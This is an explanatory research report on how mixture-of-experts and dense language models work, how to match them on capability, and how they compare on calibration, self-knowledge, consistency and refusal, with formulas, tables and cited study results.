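# Do sparse and dense language models differ on safety-relevant behaviours at matched capability?

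## How does a sparse model differ from a dense one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, using billions of learned numbers called weights or parameters. A dense model uses all its weights for every piece of text. A sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, stores many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each piece. Developers can therefore build a much larger model without a matching rise in computation. As of late 2026, most of the leading models with downloadable weights are sparse.

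Safety tests mostly measure whether a model's confidence is warranted, whether it answers the same question the same way twice, or whether it declines to help with a crime, rather than how many questions it gets right. Two models with equal scores on ordinary tasks could still differ on any of these tests. It is hard to establish whether sparse and dense models differ in this way, partly because a sparse model leaves most of its weights idle, so "equally large" has no single meaning.

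### One token through an MoE layer

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In Mixtral 8x7B, the MoE that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately. In the simplest version, it multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length.

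Feed-forward layers hold most of a large model's weights, so they are the obvious place to save computation. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts their share at 90% for PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. An MoE model can keep the same attention layers, but it replaces the single feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, called experts. It also adds a router, a small learned network that scores the experts for each token and picks the top few.

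*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the formula in its usual form:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $s(h)$ is the list of router scores, one per expert. TopK keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The weights $g_i(h)$ come from a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The layer's output $y$ is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

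In a made-up layer with four experts, A to D, only the two with the highest router scores run for each token. For one token, the router gives A a score of 1.2, B −0.3, C 2.2 and D 0.4, so C and A run. A softmax over their two scores gives C a weight of 0.73 and A a weight of 0.27. If the first entry of C's output is 4.0 and the first entry of A's is −1.0, the first entry of the layer's output is 0.73 × 4.0 + 0.27 × (−1.0) = 2.65. The other entries are calculated the same way, and the model adds the result to the token's vector before the next layer. If D had scored 1.3, it would have run instead of A. When two experts' scores are this close, a very small change in the input can swap one expert's parameters for another's, which doesn't happen in a dense layer.

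Mixtral applies the softmax only to the scores of the selected experts, as in the example. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes a version that applies the softmax to the scores of all the experts and then selects among them. C would then get a weight of 0.62 and A 0.23, and the two weights would no longer sum to one.

Each layer has its own router, which chooses experts separately for every token. In Mixtral, a token passes through 32 routers, each of which picks one of 28 possible pairs of experts. The word "expert" is slightly misleading because it suggests that each block specialises in a subject such as chemistry or law. Jiang and colleagues found no obvious pattern by topic in how Mixtral assigns tokens to experts.

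*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the architecture to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues. All the experts in that design usually ran on every input, so adding experts added computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran only the top few experts for each input, so adding experts no longer required a matching increase in computation.

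### Load balancing, shared experts and conversion

If nothing corrects it during training, a router may start sending most tokens to a few experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so the rarely used experts stay weak and the router sends even more tokens to the others. Uneven traffic also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

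The common remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In the form that Cai and colleagues give, the penalty is

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $D_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and perfectly even traffic, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with full probability, it is 4. Developers usually multiply it by something like 0.01, so that it nudges the router without drowning out the main task of predicting text.

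Another method replaces the penalty with a bias term for each expert's score. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes adjusting this term according to how far the expert's load is from the average. The software company JetBrains tested the method in short runs for its small MoE, Mellum2, and found that it matched the penalty or slightly improved the use of experts. The company kept the penalty because the standard open-source software already supported it, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

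The amount of text over which the load must be balanced also matters. If every small batch must be spread evenly, a batch containing only code has to be split among all the experts, so none can specialise in code. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes balancing over the global batch instead, with the stated aim of encouraging specialisation. However, as Li points out, an even load does not prove that the experts have specialised usefully.

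Some MoE models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router picks, making these models in effect partly dense. Shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the other experts don't each have to relearn it. Developers disagree about whether this helps. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with one shared expert and 64 others, eight of which run on each token, and reports that models without a shared expert tended to do worse. The Mellum2 team saw no measurable gain at its scale and a loss of speed. Where shared experts exist, they seem to contribute heavily to the model's answers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the experts that contributed most often to answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and in the models with shared experts, the top ten were all shared ones.

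A developer can train an MoE from scratch or convert a trained dense model, which researchers call upcycling. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the simplest conversion makes each expert the same size as the dense model's feed-forward layer. If the developer also copies that layer's parameters into every expert, the experts start out identical. If the weights $g_i$ also sum to one, the new layer gives exactly the old layer's output no matter which experts run, so the two models behave differently only after further training.

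A converted model is useful to study because it shares most of its history with its dense parent. Models trained separately may differ in their data, length of training and post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For this reason, Li warns against using capability figures from different papers to infer the effect of architecture, and the same warning must apply to safety scores.

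### Total and active parameters

Total parameters are all the weights that a model stores. Active parameters are the ones it uses to process one token. Sparsity, as the word is used from here on, is the share of a layer's experts left unused for a given token. (Jiang and colleagues call the total the "sparse parameter count", which invites confusion.) Three models that researchers often study show the range:

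| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Sparsity | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 75% | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 87.5% | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 93.75% | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Those for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from the Qwen Team, except the exact parameter counts, which come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). None of the three models has shared experts.

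Qwen3 uses fine-grained experts, meaning many small blocks instead of a few big ones. Choosing eight of 128 experts gives each layer about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, compared with 28 in Mixtral.

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters rather than the 56 billion its name suggests, because its experts share the attention weights and the tables that translate between tokens and vectors. The total can be calculated from the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues publish. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million weights, so eight experts in each of 32 layers make 45.1 billion. Attention adds about 1.3 billion and the tables about 0.3 billion. With two experts per layer instead of eight, the same arithmetic gives 12.9 billion active parameters. That is 28% of the total, although only 25% of the experts are in use, because attention always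 runs.

The active parameter count also depends on which weights are included. OpenAI reports 19.12 billion weights in gpt-oss-20b's expert layers. Four of the 32 experts are active for each token, which is an eighth of those weights, or 2.39 billion. Attention adds 0.64 billion. OpenAI's published figure of 3.61 billion also includes the table that turns vectors back into tokens (0.58 billion) but, by its stated convention, excludes the equally large table at the input.

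Newer designs make it even harder to describe a model with a single active-parameter count. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with 16 billion active parameters while it writes and 8 billion while it reads the prompt, and excludes another 196 billion parameters that belong to a separate component.

Computation per token depends roughly on the number of active parameters, while memory depends on the total number, since any expert may be needed for the next token. A 30B-A3B model therefore needs as much memory as a 30-billion-parameter model, as Raschka notes when explaining the name, but its computation per token is closer to that of a 3-billion-parameter model.

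### How common sparse models are

Eleven of the twelve leading open-weight models shown in the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Open Source Models* in November 2026 were sparse, and the other was Qwen3.8 27B. The top entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, under 4%. Dense models are still common among smaller models. They make up five of the eight distinct models at the top of the company's *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, but none of the eleven in its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. It is therefore hard to find a current dense model of similar ability to a leading sparse one, and most direct comparisons have to use small or older models.

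Developers of closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, seldom say whether those models are sparse, let alone how many parameters are active. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, found no parameter count for GLM-4 (0520), only a speculative outside estimate of 200 billion.

### The behaviours to compare

Sparse and dense models have matched capability here if their measured performance on stated tasks is equal, regardless of their sizes. The report compares five behaviours in models matched this way.

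A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are correct. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer and to abstain on the rest. A model can be well calibrated on average and still rarely say "I don't know".

Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same or an equivalent input, such as a question and its paraphrase. Refusal means declining a harmful request, and a good test also checks that the model does not refuse harmless ones. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific dataset.

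### Why anyone would expect a difference

It is reasonable to expect no difference in safety-relevant behaviour between sparse and dense models of matched capability. The architectures differ mainly in their feed-forward layers, and much of what a safety test measures comes from post-training, which a developer can apply to either kind of model. OpenAI, for instance, taught the gpt-oss models to refuse illicit requests during post-training.

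One reason to expect a difference is conditional computation, which means that the input determines which weights run. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) points out that the router can select different experts for different types of prompt. If training concentrated the tendency to refuse in a few experts, a harmful request worded to avoid them might not be refused. Answers might also be less stable under small changes of wording, because the router can switch between experts that are nearly tied, as in the example with A and D.

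The other reason is that a sparse model stores more weights per unit of computation. A dense model stores one weight for each weight it uses on a token, while Mixtral stores 3.6 and Qwen3-30B-A3B about nine. The extra weights clearly improve capability. The Qwen Team reports that its MoE base models perform about as well as its dense ones with a fifth of the active parameters, after training on the same data. But the extra weights may not improve every ability equally. A model with many weights and little computation per token might recall more facts than a dense model of equal overall capability but reason less well about them, which could affect how well it evaluates its own answers.

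Sparse models may also respond differently to training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that MoEs overfit more to repeated data, fitting the particular examples at the expense of new ones. Fedus and colleagues describe an earlier sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters that, compared with dense models, learned four times as efficiently in its initial training but fine-tuned poorly on reasoning-heavy tasks. Emergent misalignment results from fine-tuning on a small, repetitive dataset, so a difference like this could make sparse models more or less prone to it.

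## What should a sparse model be matched to?

A dense model can be matched to a sparse one in at least five ways. The two can have equal active parameters, equal total parameters, equal training compute and data, equal pretraining loss, or equal scores on some set of tasks. These choices usually lead to different dense models, so a claim such as "sparse models are worse calibrated" could be true under one match and false under another.

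### Five ways to choose a partner

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a convenient example because the Qwen Team pretrained it on the same 36 trillion tokens as the six dense models in its family, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. The closest dense model is therefore Qwen3-4B if we match active parameters, but Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, if we match total parameters.

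Matching on training compute again selects the smaller model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so two models trained on the same text use about the same compute if they have equal active parameters. A dense 32-billion-parameter model given the sparse model's training compute could have trained on only about 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion.

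*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) warns that the active parameter count is only a rough guide to compute. The smallest MoE in that study has 108 million active parameters. Based on its published dimensions, about 82 million of these are in the two tables that convert between tokens and vectors. Half of those are in the input table, which takes almost no compute because the model only looks up a row for each token.

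Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Matching models on loss avoids having to choose a benchmark, but the models must share a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and be tested on the same unseen text. Loss matching also suits base models better than assistants, since post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text.

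That leaves measured performance, which is what "matched capability" means here. The Qwen Team's scores for its base models show how much the answer then depends on the task:

| Benchmark | Dense 4B | Dense 8B | Dense 14B | Dense 32B | Sparse 30B-A3B | Where the sparse model falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 73.0 | 76.9 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 | Just above 14B |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, many languages) | 56.3 | 59.4 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 67.0 | Between 14B and 32B |
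| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.8 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 91.8 | Between 8B and 14B |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.1 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 59.0 | Between 4B and 8B |
| CRUX-O (predicting a program's output) | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 67.2 | Between 8B and 14B |
| MultiPL-E (writing code in several languages) | 53.1 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 67.1 | 66.5 | Just below 32B |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 | 39.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | No single place |

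On GPQA, the dense 8B model beats the dense 14B one, so the sparse model's score falls between 4B and 8B, between 8B and 14B, and between 14B and 32B. Some of the other positions are also uncertain. The three largest dense models are within 1.3 points of each other on MATH, so a slightly different set of problems could move the sparse model up by a whole size. But noise alone can't explain a range from under 8B to almost 32B. The sparse model tends to match larger dense models on knowledge and smaller ones on mathematics.

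### Knowledge and reasoning scale differently

Studies before 2024, including one by Artetxe and colleagues, mostly found that MoEs did better than dense models at equal compute and worse at equal total parameters. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argued that whether MoEs do worse at equal total parameters depends on the task. It supported this with two mathematical results, experiments on artificial tasks, and pretraining runs.

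The result on reasoning concerns a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The model reads a list of the lines and has to decide whether some point is joined to both the start and the finish. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer that answers at the last token needs a width that grows almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts it has. Attention compresses the whole list into one vector per attention head, and the length of the vector is the model's width. If the vector is too short, it can't hold enough information about the start's neighbours to compare them with the finish's neighbours. The experts receive only the compressed list, so adding more of them can't recover the lost information. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a dense model whose width equals the number of points can solve the puzzle.

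At equal total parameters, experts have to be paid for in width. A one-layer dense model of width $m_d$ has on the order of $m_d^2$ parameters, and an MoE with $K$ experts and width $m_s$ has on the order of $K m_s^2$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m_s = \frac{m_d}{\sqrt{K}}$$

An MoE with 64 experts and the same total parameter count as a dense model of width 1,024 would have a width of 128. With enough experts, the sparse model becomes too narrow to solve a puzzle that the dense model can solve.

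The lower bound holds for any computation after the attention step, so a dense model as narrow as the MoE would fail too. The theorem is about width, and it gives no reason to expect an MoE to reason worse than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. It also doesn't cover models with many layers, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48, or models that write out intermediate steps.

The other result is about pure memorisation, where the model has to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of $n$ random sequences, whose tokens are vectors of length $m$. A router can divide the sequences about evenly among $K$ experts, so each expert only has to memorise about $n/K$ of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the MoE then needs about $n/K + Km$ active parameters and $n + Km$ in total. The active count is smallest when $K = \sqrt{n/m}$. For a million sequences and vectors of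 length 100, that means 100 experts and active parameters in the tens of thousands. A dense model needs about a million, because there are $2^n$ ways to label the sequences and a model with fewer parameters can't represent them all. The two models have about the same number of total parameters.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained small models on an artificial version of each task. In the first, models memorised a phone book of made-up names and numbers. The largest phone book that a model could recall with over 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, and an MoE with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the second, models had to find the shortest path through an unfamiliar graph with 50 points. Extra experts helped little here, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

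For the pretraining runs, the team trained dense models with widths from 256 to 4,096 and MoEs with widths from 256 to 1,024. Most of the MoEs had between 8 and 64 experts per layer, two of which ran on each token. Each model had 20 layers and was trained on 63 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. At equal total parameters, the MoEs scored about the same as the dense models on five tests of world knowledge, such as TriviaQA, but worse on nine tests of common sense and five of mathematics.

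In mathematics, the MoEs also relied more on problems they had seen. Above 159 million parameters, the gap between accuracy on problems from the training data and accuracy on similar new ones was larger for MoEs than for dense models.

The comparison closest to matched capability held perplexity fixed instead of size. At equal perplexity, the MoEs did better than the dense models on world knowledge and about the same on reasoning. So two models can predict text equally well but have different strengths. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the general training text included the benchmarks' training sets, which may have helped whichever models memorise best.

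In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained MoEs with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. At equal training loss, TriviaQA accuracy was about the same at every level of sparsity, but models with more active compute did better at mathematics. Jelassi and colleagues had instead found that, at equal loss, sparser models were better at knowledge and no different at reasoning. In both studies, sparser models were stronger at knowledge relative to reasoning than denser models with the same loss, which is what matters for matching.

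Nakamura and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem and further training with reinforcement learning raised scores but did not remove the pattern. They suggest that very sparse models give each expert too little training text. In their runs, reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on almost 1,200 tokens per parameter, so this explanation may not apply to current models, and the researchers expect more data to favour sparser designs.

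The knowledge half of the claim has now had a much larger test, on released models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li put 1,311 factual questions to 201 models. The questions range from common facts to the research field of little-known computer scientists, and the selection avoids answers that a model could work out. For the 93 open-weight models with known sizes that he kept for the analysis, he then fitted the line

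$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

where $A$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For the 41 MoE models among them, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.67) and active parameters for 41%. The slope $\alpha$ was 0.145 for MoEs by total parameters and 0.151 for the 52 dense models. A tenfold increase in stored parameters thus adds about 15 percentage points in either architecture.

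Equal slopes alone don't show that an MoE knows as much as a dense model of the same total size, since one line could lie above the other. But the lines seem close. Bojie Li reports that fitting only the MoEs would raise his highest size estimates by about 18%, far less than the method's error of about a factor of three. The models come from many developers, so the result is a correlation across mixed data and training methods. At up to 1.6 trillion parameters, it supports the finding about knowledge from *Mixture of Parrots*, but it doesn't test the one about reasoning.

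One outlier in this study shows how a safety behaviour can affect a capability score. Llama 4 Scout, an MoE with 109 billion total parameters, scored like a model with about 18 billion. This is close to its 17 billion active parameters, but Bojie Li suspects that its training made it decline many questions. His scoring gives "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Matching models on such a score before testing their self-knowledge would pair a cautious model with one that knows less.

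### Why one score is not enough

If knowledge depends mainly on total parameters and reasoning depends more on active ones, a single capability score can't match a sparse model to a dense one on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sparse model gets 70% of knowledge questions and 50% of reasoning questions right, and a dense model gets 60% of each, so their averages are equal. The sparse model would still answer more questions correctly than the dense one on a calibration test made of trivia, and fewer on one made of mathematics. A gap in calibration on either test could come from this difference in accuracy rather than from how the models assign confidence to their answers.

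Researchers should therefore state which tasks they matched the models on, and those tasks should resemble the safety test. Researchers who test calibration on trivia, for example, should match the models on other trivia questions. It is less clear what to match for refusal, which doesn't depend on getting an answer right. The best approach is probably to compare the sparse model with two dense models, one equal to it in knowledge and one equal in reasoning. If the sparse model refuses more than both, or less than both, a mismatch in either ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

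The two models should also have been released around the same time. Bojie Li found that, at a fixed total size, scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose by about two points a month across releases, while scores on the factual test SimpleQA barely changed. So a new sparse model and an older dense one with equal overall scores would probably differ in their mix of knowledge and reasoning even if architecture had no effect.

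### Holding resources equal

Controlled training runs avoid many of these problems because one team trains both models. The team can't match capability in advance, but the runs show how much the result depends on which resource the team holds equal.

Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained one MoE and two dense models on 426 million tokens of simple children's stories. The MoE had 21.06 million parameters and used 14.77 million of them per token. One dense model matched the active count and the other the total. Wael trained each three times from different random starting points, and the average losses on unseen stories were:

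| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active parameters | 14.89 million | 14.89 million | 1.6545 |
| MoE | 21.06 million | 14.77 million | 1.5788 |
| Dense, equal total parameters | 21.06 million | 21.06 million | 1.5608 |

The MoE's performance was about four fifths of the way from the smaller dense model's to the larger one's, and the three models ranked in the same order in all three repetitions. During training, the MoE moved further ahead of the smaller dense model and got closer to the larger one.

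To match the parameter counts, Wael made the dense models wider, which also enlarged their vocabulary tables. Not counting those tables, the MoE uses about 7.1 million parameters per token, while the dense model meant to match it uses only 5.3 million. This difference may explain some of the MoE's advantage. Whether to count the vocabulary tables matters more at this size than it would for a model with billions of parameters.

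*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the same ranking with a more extreme design. After about 10,000 training steps, its MoE overtook a dense model with equal compute, but it did clearly worse than a dense model with equal total parameters, whose feed-forward layers did 93 times as much computation per token. Even at equal active parameters, which model does better can depend on the amount of training text. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoEs with 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models after 400 million tokens and better after 2 billion.

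Wael's larger dense model performed better at equal total parameters, but it used about 40% more parameters on every token. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares MoE and dense models with equal total parameters, training compute and data. Since an MoE needs less computation per token, equal compute lets it process more tokens. After searching for a good MoE design, the team trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion.

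With total parameters and compute fixed, the best MoEs used about 20% of their parameters per token. At 2 billion parameters, such a model beat its dense counterpart by 0.0064 bits per character, a measure of text-prediction error on which these models score around 0.5. MoEs beat dense models at any active share between about 15% and 48%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 11%, is sparser than that, as are the largest current models. Their developers want to save computation per token rather than beat a dense model of equal total size.

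However, the winning 2-billion-parameter MoE was trained on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model. To make the data equal as well, Li and colleagues trained MoEs with 3 and 7 billion parameters on multiple passes over the dense model's smaller dataset. The MoEs still predicted text better than the dense models, so the answer to the title question is yes for prediction.

The benchmark scores after fine-tuning are less favourable. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter MoE scored 32.9% after training on fresh text but 24.6% after training on repeated text, which is about what guessing would give. The dense model scored 31.3%. The MoE beat the dense model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when trained on fresh text, but on only four when trained on repeated text. The dense model had almost twice the training compute, so these results don't show how it would compare with an MoE under equal conditions.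 The drop from fresh to repeated text is still informative because those two MoEs had the same compute. It fits the finding in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that MoEs overfit more to repeated data. Repetition seems to have greatly reduced the MoE's knowledge while leaving its text prediction almost unchanged, which is another reason not to match on loss alone.

Phone makers are also limited by memory. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula for loss to a series of small training runs. The formula predicts that, with the same training compute, an MoE will beat a dense model that takes up the same memory, once that memory exceeds a quarter of a gigabyte. Wael's result looks like the reverse, but Wael trained both models on the same amount of text rather than with the same compute. A dense model of equal total size uses more compute per token, so it sees less text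 when compute is fixed. Researchers who match models on total parameters therefore also need to say whether they matched data or compute.

### Confounds that survive a match

Matching the scores of two released models leaves many other differences between them. Any of these could produce a gap in a safety test:

- Training data. Models from different developers have read different text. Even the same text can affect the two architectures differently, as the results on repeated data and short training runs suggest.
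- Post-training. Developers can't always use the same method for both architectures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, compares a dense 14B model with a 30B-A3B one and warns that the standard form of GRPO breaks on the sparse model. GRPO is a common training method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. The problem isn't universal, since Nakamura and colleagues used GRPO on their small MoEs and improved their arithmetic.
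- Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. The Qwen Team distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense models up to 14B from either Qwen3-32B or the larger sparse model Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen3-32B itself was not a student. A match on total parameters would therefore compare the sparse model with a possible teacher. Qwen3-14B is a better partner in this respect, although it may have picked up habits from a sparse teacher. The method also pushes a student's probabilities towards its teacher's, which could directly affect calibration.
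- Conversion from a dense model. A converted MoE has had more training than its dense parent, and if its experts started as copies, it may behave more like a dense model than an MoE trained from scratch would. Li and colleagues left conversion to future work.
- Quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a 30-billion-parameter MoE takes up 15 gigabytes, the same as a dense model of 7.5 billion parameters at 16 bits. People who choose models by memory may therefore compare an MoE with coarse parameters to a dense model with precise ones. Rounding could also change which experts run when their scores are nearly tied.

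Time limits add to the last problem. Dense models are usually slower than sparse ones of similar ability, so a time limit can make them look less capable than they are. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), models tried to reproduce known security flaws within a time limit. The dense Qwen 3.8 27B solved 4 of 12 difficult runs at 16 bits per parameter and 8 of 12 at 8 bits. The study attributes at least part of the low 16-bit score to runs that hit the time limit.

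### The ideal experiment

In a clean test, one team would first train dense models of perhaps five sizes and MoEs at two or three levels of sparsity, all from scratch on the same text in the same order, without repetition. Each design would need at least three runs from different random starting points, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for a difference between architectures.

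The team would then post-train all the models in the same way, without distillation, using a method it had already checked on both architectures. It would store the models at the same precision and give them the same number of tokens to answer, rather than the same amount of time. It would measure knowledge and reasoning separately, and use the ladder to find the dense size that equals each MoE on knowledge and the size that equals it on reasoning. It would then run the safety tests and compare each MoE with both of its dense matches. Including several levels of sparsity matters because an effect of architecture should usually grow or shrink as sparsity changes, while an accident of one training run need not.

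The pretraining part is feasible because Li and colleagues trained about 250 models and released them all. But their 7-billion-parameter models are too weak for the rest, since they answer about a third of MMLU questions correctly and so have little knowledge on which to test calibration.

Pairs from a single developer are the nearest substitute. The best match for Qwen3-30B-A3B is probably Qwen3-14B, which shares its pretraining data and distillation and scores within five points of it on all 15 benchmarks for base models. Among newer pairs, the dense 27B and sparse 35B-A3B versions of Qwen 3.5 each succeeded in 1 of the 12 difficult runs in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, and those of Qwen 3.6 each succeeded in 4. Twelve runs are too few to establish that the models are equal. Even if the runs are independent, 4 successes out of 12 are compatible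 with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

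## Are sparse models as well calibrated, and do they know what they do not know?

Calibration has an exact definition, and at least one study has measured it in a sparse and a dense model from the same family. Self-knowledge is harder to measure, because a model that often replies "I don't know" may be detecting gaps in its knowledge, or it may be declining many questions whether or not it could answer them.

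### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) of them right. It gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 20 (50%) of them right. The gap is 10 percentage points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

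A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the same model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 68%, its ECE would be zero, because 68 of them are right. But its confidence wouldn't help a reader find the 32 mistakes.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, it is 0.67. Lowering the model's two confidence levels to 80% and 50% would reduce its ECE to zero but leave its AUROC at 0.67, because the order of the answers would not change.

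Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, or by asking it to state a number. The two measures may differ because the stated number is itself generated text.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models' stated confidence with their accuracy on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, and the researchers calculated the true odds from US life tables. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

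The likely reason, according to Michael and colleagues, is that difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. The same test is harder for the weaker of two models, so that model will tend to look more overconfident whatever its architecture. This is another reason to match models on accuracy before comparing their calibration.

Post-training can also change calibration a great deal on its own. Two of the eleven models, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, are sparse and share a base model. They scored almost the same on the lifespan questions (53.3% and 54.4%), but V3's ECE was 0.124 and R1's was 0.031.

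### A dense and a sparse Qwen3

The main same-family comparison comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They measured token-based confidence in the dense Qwen3-4B, the sparse Qwen3-30B and three dense models from other families. On four classification tasks, they divided the probability of the model's chosen answer by the total probability of all the permitted answers. On arithmetic and trivia, where the range of possible answers is open, they let the model answer and then asked it whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Its confidence was

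$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The results for the two Qwen3 models were:

| Task | Accuracy, dense 4B | Accuracy, sparse 30B | ECE, dense 4B | ECE, sparse 30B | AUROC, dense 4B | AUROC, sparse 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 84.4% | 89.1% | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.817 | 0.778 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2% | 85.1% | 0.196 | 0.124 | 0.803 | 0.847 |
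| AG News (sorting news stories) | 85.6% | 83.5% | 0.132 | 0.155 | 0.750 | 0.710 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 79.6% | 87.4% | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.5% | 96.4% | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.773 | 0.787 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2% | 73.0% | 0.255 | 0.181 | 0.829 | 0.859 |
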